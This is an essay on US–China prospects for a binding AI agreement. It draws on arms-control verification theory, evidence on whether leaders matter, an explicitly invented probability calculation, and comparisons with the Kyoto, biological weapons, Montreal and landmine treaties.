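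Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build and spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded after satellites had made missile silos easy to count.

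The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending easier monitoring would have prevented. A comparison within one negotiation is more persuasive. In the early 1980s Washington proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and Moscow refused. American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the second round of talks, they proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

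This change was partly technical and partly political. Soviet leaders under Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman rightly count this as a new assessment of the security risk, but another leader might have believed the generals. The theory treats each state as a single actor, with no separate role for its leader. In practice, a leader judges how dangerous inspections are and how much an advantage is worth.

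The second judgement matters a great deal for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes this would set G very high and want near-perfect monitoring before trusting China. Biden's advisers also wanted a large lead, though they put it less bluntly.

Vaynman has since given leaders a larger role. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in one country makes agreements more likely. A government that is sure its rival will cheat does not bother to negotiate. A new leader or a crisis makes it less sure, and it may then risk a deal with intensive monitoring, even if it does not believe the new leader is better than the last one.

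This argument does not fit January 2025 easily. Trump had been president before, and within weeks of returning he made clear that he opposed AI rules, so Beijing faced less uncertainty than a change of president usually brings. His reversals on chip exports may have made American policy harder to predict, and the two governments did begin talks in 2026. But Vaynman expects rivals who take such a risk to insist on close monitoring, and the US-China talks produced no monitoring.

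Frequent changes of leader can also make promises less believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how Washington could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The officials who make such a promise may not be in office when it has to be kept, and their aims could change once they had the power to break it. A President Harris would have faced this problem in any negotiation with Xi, who knew that Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order and could expect another American election in 2028.

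### Applying the theory to AI

Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be most intrusive for things that are small, quick to make, spread across many sites or hard to tell apart from civilian goods. They think warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance. Frontier AI is more like cyber weapons. Inspectors can count chips, but a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. To tell the difference, inspectors might need to see code or model weights, the kind of secrets that Leicht expects governments to guard.

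Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They concluded that the United States and China could probably check each other's compliance with many agreements, even at short notice, if the governments have the political will and allow physical inspections. They also found that most methods would need years of research first, and that a government trying to cheat could spread a large training run over many small sites.

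Under this theory, how much a verification method reveals matters as well as how much cheating it catches. Inspectors could re-run a sample of a data centre's work to confirm what its chips had been doing, but both governments would have to trust the computers used for the re-run not to leak secrets. Alternatively, engineers could restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, so that each group could still run a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to enter the building but would not need to see any code. Like the missile sensor of 1987, this method would check one narrow fact without exposing most secrets.

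An independent inspectorate, which the red-lines campaigners favour, is another way to reduce the risk. Coe and Vaynman accept that it could work in principle, but each government would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it. Iraq's experience suggests that this trust would be hard to establish. China's closed political system would also make its government warier of inspectors than a more open government would be.

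Leadership could have changed some of this. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An American government that started such a programme in early 2025 might have had a tested device by the end of 2026, but would still have had to install it and persuade China to do the same. The verification problem is therefore structural, in that any president would have faced it, but not permanent.

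### What governments and firms would give up

Many people who hold the structural explanation also assume that limits on AI would cost governments and companies too much. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out civilian costs, but a footnote gives an example of how they could matter. The interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles. Cheating would have been easy to spot, since nobody would have had to distinguish army lorries from commercial ones, but the ban would have deprived the powers of all the economic benefits of those vehicles.

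A limit on the computing power used to train a model presents a similar choice. It is simpler to check than a ban on particular dangerous abilities, but it holds back useful models along with dangerous ones. Finke (2026) studies such an agreement in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to bring a "substantial, sustained increase in GDP growth rates". In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, one extra percentage point of growth is worth about $300 billion in the first year. Investors would lose too. Macron's €109 billion for French AI was a bet that companies would be free to build and sell larger models.

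The United States would also give up part of its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. A country outside the agreement could use the pause to catch up, and developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months. Finke therefore expects governments to want a way out of the limit, and recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. Governments would give up less under a temporary limit than under a permanent one. Developers could also keep improving their data and algorithms during the limit, so progress would slow but not stop.

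In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the premise more directly, arguing that clear rules can attract investment and that a technological lead is too short-lived to justify giving up safety for it. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The argument is a good reply to companies that say every safety test helps China, but it is less convincing about a limit on training. Much of the research linking regulation to innovation concerns environmental rules, which a factory can often meet by making the same product more cleanly. A company barred from training a larger model has no equivalent option except getting more out of a smaller one.

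The economic premise therefore depends heavily on the red line in question.

| Proposed limit | What states and firms would give up | Temptation to cheat | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launches | Almost nothing, since both powers say they do this already | Low | Barely possible from outside |
| Chatbots disclose that they are machines | A notice, and some covert propaganda | Low for most firms, higher for intelligence agencies | By testing public products |
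| No model copies itself without human authorisation | Little, since developers want to keep control of their models | Low | By testing models before release |
| No model significantly improves itself without human authorisation | Little if approval is routine, a great deal if it is rare | High if approval is rare | Only with access to laboratories |
| A limit on computing power for training | Larger models and the growth expected from them | High | By tracking chips and inspecting data centres |

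The theory and the economic premise both give strong reasons to expect failure in the last row, and possibly in the one above it, but much weaker reasons in the first three. If neither side wants to cheat, an agreement needs little monitoring. This helps explain why Biden and Xi could make their 2024 promise on nuclear weapons without inspections. The same reasoning suggests that they could have put the promise in a treaty.

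States may have failed to agree even narrow red lines simply because the benefit was small. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which a state would not arm anyway, because no agreement is needed. Red lines could still be useful in those cases by preventing accidents and restraining reckless companies, which the model does not cover. But governments may see little reason to spend years negotiating a ban on something they do not plan to do. Or they may fear that a small treaty will lead to a larger one, as the Trump administration's delegates said when they voted against three days of talks on military AI. That objection had much more to do with who was in office than with verification or cost, so the contingent explanation is strongest for the narrow prohibitions.

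### Evidence that leaders matter

A leader's effect is hard to measure because countries often change leaders when other conditions are already changing. A recession can bring down a government, for example, and the economy may then recover regardless of who takes over. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of these deaths was close to random, and so largely unrelated to conditions such as recessions.

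Jones and Olken found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000 and compared economic growth in the five years before each leader's death with growth in the five years after. The variance of these changes was about 31 percent higher than the same countries' ordinary ups and downs would produce if leaders made no difference. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. As a check, they repeated the comparison with dates five and six years before the deaths and found no such effect.

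Unusual changes in growth followed the deaths of autocrats, but the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent afterwards. Jones and Olken concluded that leaders matter most where institutions do little to restrain them. But the economists Easterly and Pennings, who estimated the contributions of individual leaders, found that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely than democratic ones to have statistically significant effects on growth.

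Jones and Olken's result may understate how much an American president matters to an AI treaty. Applied directly, it would suggest that Xi matters more than any American president, but presidents have much more freedom in foreign policy than over the economy, as Trump showed when he went from no talks on AI to three summits. Studying deaths in office also tends to understate how much an election can change. In many democracies, a leader who dies is replaced by someone from the same party, and Jones and Olken note that their method cannot detect a leader's influence if the successor is similar. Harris and Trump differed much more on international cooperation than a president and vice president usually do.

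Evidence on how individual leaders affect security is limited. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that they might have missed a change. Their later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), compares successful and failed assassination attempts on leaders from 1875 to 2004. It reports that killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy 13 percentage points more likely in the following year, and that assassinations affected the intensity of small conflicts.

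These findings are good evidence that leaders are not interchangeable, but they are a poor guide to treaties. A leader can wreck an economy or intensify a war without anyone else's consent, but needs other governments to make a treaty. Since a leader can refuse a treaty alone, leaders have much more power to block an agreement than to secure one.

Oran Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) calls leadership critical to bargaining over international agreements and distinguishes three forms. Structural leaders use their country's power as leverage, entrepreneurial leaders broker deals, and intellectual leaders supply ideas. On AI, scientists and the red-lines campaigners have supplied ideas, and countries such as the Netherlands and Austria have acted as brokers. Only the United States and perhaps China have enough chips, models and market power to be structural leaders,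 so other governments could not easily replace Washington once it lost interest.

In *International regime formation and leadership*, Hall (1994) used the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which both the United States and the Soviet Union joined, to test Young's ideas. Hall concluded that political leadership was necessary but not sufficient for success. If this is also true of AI, the 2025 policy turn could have been enough to prevent an agreement, but a different president could still have failed to get one.

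### An illustrative calculation

How much a US president could have mattered depends on whether the other conditions for an agreement were met. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that one should ask whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Suppose that a binding US–China agreement on AI requires American willingness, Chinese willingness and workable verification. All the probabilities below are invented.

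In a hypothetical example, China's willingness and workable verification each have a probability of 0.3, while American willingness has a probability of 0.05 under one president and 0.25 under another. If an agreement requires all three and they are independent, its chance is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.45 percent, under the first president and 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.25 percent, under the second. An agreement is five times as likely under the second president, but the chance of failure is still 97.75 percent.

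The three conditions are probably not independent. China might be more willing to accept limits if the United States did too, and if both governments were willing, they could pay for research on verification and open their data centres. The table shows what happens if each condition becomes more likely once the earlier ones are met. Its last column gives the chance of agreement under a president certain to be willing, like the treaty champion described earlier.

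| Assumption | China willing, if the US is | Verification workable, if both are willing | US willingness 0.05 | US willingness 0.25 | US willingness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45% | 2.25% | 9% |
| China responds to the US | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 18% |
| China responds and both invest in verification | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.8% | 14% | 56% |

In every row, the second president is five times as likely as the first to get an agreement, but the difference between them grows from less than two percentage points to more than eleven, which is a serious loss. The chance under the second president still can't exceed 25 percent, however cooperative China becomes, because the president must first be willing. An agreement is more likely than not only in the bottom right-hand corner, where the president is fully committed and China and the engineers both respond well.

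China's record in 2024 gives mixed support for the more hopeful rows. China matched the American promise on nuclear weapons but did not join the United States in the Seoul plan or the blueprint on military AI. American enthusiasm could backfire if Beijing saw it as an attempt to keep China in second place. If that lowered China's willingness to 0.2, the second president's chance would drop to 1.5 percent.

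A narrow prohibition that needs no inspections does not have to meet the verification condition. With China's willingness at 0.6, the chance of agreement is then 3 percent under the first president, 15 percent under the second and 60 percent under one who is certain to be willing. American willingness is the main obstacle in this case, and a president who made such a prohibition a priority would have had a better than even chance of securing it. Biden's officials favoured human control of nuclear launches and had already got China to promise it, so a Democratic successor's willingness to make that promise binding might have been well above 0.25. Nothing in their record justifies a similar figure for limits on what American companies may build.

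## Past treaties on which the United States led, changed course or stayed out

The probabilities in that calculation are invented, but the United States has changed its position on real treaties. Four of them help separate the effect of American leadership from other causes: the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the Mine Ban Treaty.

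### The Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions and developing countries did not. The US Senate had made its objections clear before the text existed, and before George W. Bush, whom many people remember as the president who kept the United States out, took office. On 25 July 1997 senators passed a resolution by 95 votes to 0, with five not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). They opposed signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit rich countries' emissions without binding developing countries on the same timetable. The sponsors listed in the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) range from the liberal Democrat Carl Levin to the conservative Republican Jesse Helms.

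Bill Clinton's negotiators agreed to a Kyoto Protocol text that exempted developing countries, despite the Senate's opposition to such an exemption. Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate (Bang, 2012). In March 2001 Bush opposed Kyoto on the same two grounds as the Senate, telling four senators that it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would cause "serious harm" to the economy (The White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001).

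Even if Al Gore had become president in 2001, the United States would very probably not have ratified Kyoto, because China was still exempt and a treaty still needed 67 votes in the Senate. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party*, used 26 interviews to test three explanations for the American absence. Interviewees gave the most support to the explanation that the Clinton administration had given up on ratification while still in Kyoto and wanted an agreement that made it look climate-friendly. They also gave strong support to the idea that other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, and much less to the idea that Europeans had preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States. People explaining a failure years later may make it sound more inevitable than it was, but the Senate's 95 to 0 vote is strong evidence that ratification was always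 unlikely.

Hovi, Skodvin and Andresen (2003), in *The Persistence of the Kyoto Protocol*, treat it as a puzzle that other countries went ahead with the protocol after the United States, the world's largest emitter, had left. The protocol could enter into force only if its members included industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent and Russia about 17, so once the United States left, the other countries could not reach 55 percent without Russia. This gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. It never limited emissions in the United States or China, which together produced about two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide by the time the limits applied.

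### The protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

The closest parallel to AI is the unfinished protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk.

Several countries tried to add binding checks to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991. George H. W. Bush's administration refused, arguing that the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, that no inspections would reliably find a hidden programme, and that inspectors could spy on American laboratories. Clinton's officials agreed that inspectors could miss violations, but they thought greater openness would make cheating riskier. According to Tucker's *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, this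 change of view tipped the balance in favour of talks and isolated the main opponents, China, India, Iran and Russia. Negotiations began in Geneva in 1995.

Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* describes the draft's three main elements. States would declare the facilities that could most easily be misused. Inspectors would make routine visits to some of them. A state could request a short-notice investigation of a suspicious site, an alleged attack or an unusual outbreak of disease. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text of more than 200 pages, hoping to finish the protocol by November.

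On 25 July Ambassador Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text, "even with changes". He gave three main reasons in his speech, which is reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). First, no list of relevant facilities could be complete, because the United States alone had thousands, possibly tens of thousands. Second, visits would probably miss a weapons programme. Third, visits could expose trade secrets and biodefence work. Some delegations wanted to approve the protocol without the United States, but Tóth saw little point in continuing without one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

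Mahley had also led the American delegation under Clinton. In September 2000 he told Congress that experience with chemical inspections showed how to protect confidential information, and that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* quotes this testimony and reports that Mahley later proposed and directed the Bush administration's review of the protocol. Ten months after testifying, he was calling the risks unacceptable. Tóth's text had appeared by then, but it limited routine visits to the United States to seven a year and let the host country control access. The change of administration explains Mahley's change of tone better than the text does.

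### American objections under Clinton

Many of the objections predated the Bush administration. Between 1995 and 2000, American agencies argued over whether to copy the inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention or accept something much smaller. Tucker explains in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* that the Pentagon did not want inspectors making routine visits to its biodefence laboratories.

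Drug companies were worried about inspections too. Russian inspectors had visited a few American sites in the 1990s under a separate agreement and said they could not "rule out" that the plants might be able to make weapons. *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations* (Mahley 2010) also describes drugs that kept their market after their patents expired because they were purer than rival versions, in one case by as little as three percent. The makers feared that a visitor could learn the secret just by looking at the production line. This is the problem in Coe and Vaynman's theory, where inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying.

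Mahley, who opposed the protocol, writes that finishing it was never a priority for senior American leaders. Some officials even told other delegations privately that Washington would give way if they rejected its position, so those delegations waited for concessions that never came. Rosenberg, who wanted the protocol and distrusted Mahley, similarly describes mid-level officials in deadlock while Clinton publicly called for an early agreement. *U.S. Stalls BWC Protocol Negotiations* (Rosenberg, 2001) also criticizes the administration's weak effort to recruit the biotechnology industry. Because Mahley and Rosenberg disagreed about the treaty, the points on which their accounts agree are probably true.

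American negotiators weakened the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention by obtaining loopholes in the rules for declaring biodefence facilities and a ban on taking samples during routine visits. The George W. Bush administration then complained that the protocol was too weak to catch violators. The Biden administration similarly narrowed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but later signed it.

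The Chemical Weapons Convention faced some of the same difficulties. From 1989 George H. W. Bush's administration pushed hard to finish it and forced its agencies to settle their disputes, and the American chemical industry supported it throughout. Leadership helped, but chemical weapons plants are also fewer and easier to recognise than laboratories that can grow bacteria. AI partly resembles both cases. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is conspicuous, but a copy of the finished model can run in many ordinary data centres.

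### Whether the biological protocol would have survived

Other governments also had serious reservations. Russia wanted lists of definitions and permitted quantities of germs, which *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes as legal "safe harbors" for illicit work. Russia and China wanted to drop investigations of suspicious outbreaks like the one at Sverdlovsk. Iran, India, Pakistan and China attacked Western controls on exports of biological equipment. Pakistan also wanted a right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the older draft, which was still full of disputed passages. By July, 28 states had asked for 87 changes to Tóth's text, some of them contradictory.

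People who took part disagree about what would have happened next:

- Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, said the Clinton administration "probably would have come to the same conclusion" as his own.
- Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bioweapons treaty* that it "would have embraced the protocol" and worked with its allies to finish it.
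- Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Because the talks ran on consensus, Western governments would have had to accept a harmful text or walk away.
- Jez Littlewood, who worked for the secretariat of the talks and wrote a history of them, calls the United States "the principal cause" of the collapse but says the draft "was not a done deal waiting for U.S. approval".

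Tucker, reviewing Littlewood's book, went further and wrote that the opponents could not have blocked adoption outright if Bush had supported the protocol. This is hard to reconcile with the consensus rule, unless he meant that none of them would have dared to veto it alone. By 2010 Tucker had moved closer to Ward's view and wrote that consensus would have required concessions that seriously undermined the convention. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision a huge mistake.

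Nearly everyone in this dispute had a reputation to protect, so the behaviour of other states is more useful evidence than the participants' accounts, though it is also ambiguous. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, cites an official close to the talks who says that every country at the final session except the United States backed the protocol. The others risked little by supporting it, because most had heard for months that Washington was likely to refuse. Rosenberg had warned before the rejection that hostile governments were hiding behind American silence, and Littlewood believes that several of them secretly welcomed the outcome. China's position on AI is untested for a similar reason.

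A President Gore would probably have kept the talks going beyond August 2001. They might then have produced a weaker protocol or dragged on without one. Even if they had produced a binding agreement, the United States might never have joined it. In October 1999 the Senate had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with only 48 votes in favour, and Mahley writes that neither the drug industry nor the military was enthusiastic enough to carry the biological protocol through.

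Barack Obama, the next Democratic president, did not reverse Bush's decision. In a December 2009 speech to the BWC's members, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism*, Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher said that the administration would not try to revive the negotiations. Officials had concluded that a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification. The decision suggests that the American objections were not peculiar to Bush. It also shows how hard it is to recover a lost opportunity, because by 2009 biotechnology had spread further and new talks would almost certainly have begun from the same flawed mandate. Compliance and verification were still on the agenda in August 2026, when a working group met to prepare for a 2027 review conference (NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026)).

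### The Montreal Protocol

American leadership succeeded on the ozone layer. In September 1987 two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. These chemicals were then common in refrigerators and foam. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

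Ronald Reagan's administration showed little interest in new CFC rules in its first years, but by late 1986 it was proposing a freeze followed by a near-total phase-out. The European Community wanted much less. Some of Reagan's officials tried to weaken the American position in the spring of 1987, but he sided with the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. The president and the main producers stayed the same throughout, but the science changed, with researchers reporting the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. A lawsuit by an environmental group was also pushing the agency towards domestic rules.

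Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, stressed diplomacy and cooperation with scientists in his account of the talks. The scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe stressed the commercial strategy of DuPont, the largest CFC maker, with about a quarter of world output. CFCs were cheap and brought in modest profits. If governments restricted them everywhere, customers would have to buy more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, a year before the signing.

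DuPont's commercial interest, however, came partly from policy. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it when they looked likely again. As late as March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, although the company changed its mind later that month. Diplomacy and commercial interest therefore reinforced each other, and neither deserves all the credit.

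The protocol was also an unusually good bargain. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut CFCs without other countries, the estimated benefits were more than $1.3 trillion. Almost any president would have had good reason to want such a treaty. If Reagan had sided with the sceptics in 1987, the agreement would probably have come later or been weaker, since the Europeans were asking for smaller cuts.

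### The Mine Ban Treaty

In 1994 President Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines. Two years later the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), working by consensus, agreed only to tighten restrictions on the mines. Canada then invited willing states to write a complete ban outside the CCW by December 1997. American diplomats joined the final talks in Oslo but asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before the main obligations applied. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks.

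In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force fifteen months later without the United States, Russia or China. As with Kyoto, Washington's refusal to join did not prevent a binding agreement. Its absence may have made the text stricter, because supporters did not have to accept the exceptions the United States wanted.

The Mine Ban Treaty had some influence on countries outside it. American forces are not known to have used anti-personnel mines since 1991, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. But Russia has laid very large numbers of them in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the treaty, because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia was free to use. A treaty among willing states can last for decades, but its members may reconsider when a powerful outsider threatens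 them.

After the 2026 deadlock in the CCW, supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could write a treaty without the United States, much as Canada could in 1996. But a similar treaty on frontier models would leave out the countries where most of the developers are based.

### Comparing the four treaties with AI

| Case | States that had to take part | Cost to the United States | State of the text when US policy changed | Result |
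|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Most large industrialised emitters | High | Finished and signed | In force without the US |
| BWC protocol | Every negotiating state, because of the consensus rule | Moderate, with some risk to secrets | Long draft, many objections | No protocol |
| Montreal | The main CFC producers and users | Low | Early proposals | In force with the US |
| Mine Ban | Any 40 states | Moderate for the armed forces | Nearly finished | In force without the US |
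| AI red lines for frontier models | The US and China at least | Low to very high, depending on the limit | No draft treaty | No agreement by December 2026 |

Fewer states are essential to an agreement on frontier AI than were essential to the biological protocol. This should make agreement easier, but it also makes the United States and China harder to replace. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that every additional participant makes a deal less likely, but that a deal without China would be of limited value. Kyoto's supporters could make up for the absence of the United States by winning over Russia, whereas a treaty on frontier models would have no substitute for either the United States or China.

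The proposed red lines differ in cost as much as these treaties do. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI would be cheap, as the Montreal Protocol was. A limit on computing power for training would be more like Kyoto, because the cost would be large and immediate and many senators would expect a rival to gain from it. AI companies also have no obvious product to sell in place of larger models, whereas DuPont had substitutes for CFCs.

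The sharpest difference between the two cases is that the biological weapons talks had produced a draft. Clinton started those talks, and 56 countries negotiated for six years before the Bush administration rejected the text in July 2001. Participants still disagree about whether it would have survived otherwise. In January 2025 there was no draft treaty on frontier AI for Trump to reject. Negotiators on autonomous weapons did have a rolling text, but they had not agreed that it should become a treaty, and Biden's officials had opposed one. Blaming the change in US policy for the lack of an AI treaty therefore assumes that a different president would have started negotiations as well as finished them.

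These four cases were chosen for their relevance, so they cannot show how often American leadership succeeds. Adding the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Reagan rejected in 1982, or the nuclear test ban might change the overall impression. All four also reached at least a detailed draft, so they leave out proposals that never got that far, including AI red lines. The American position was never the only thing that changed, either. Scientific understanding changed before the Montreal Protocol, and other governments' demands hardened in the last months of the biological weapons talks. The two rejections of 2001 came from the same administration within five months, so they are not fully independent evidence about how presidents behave.
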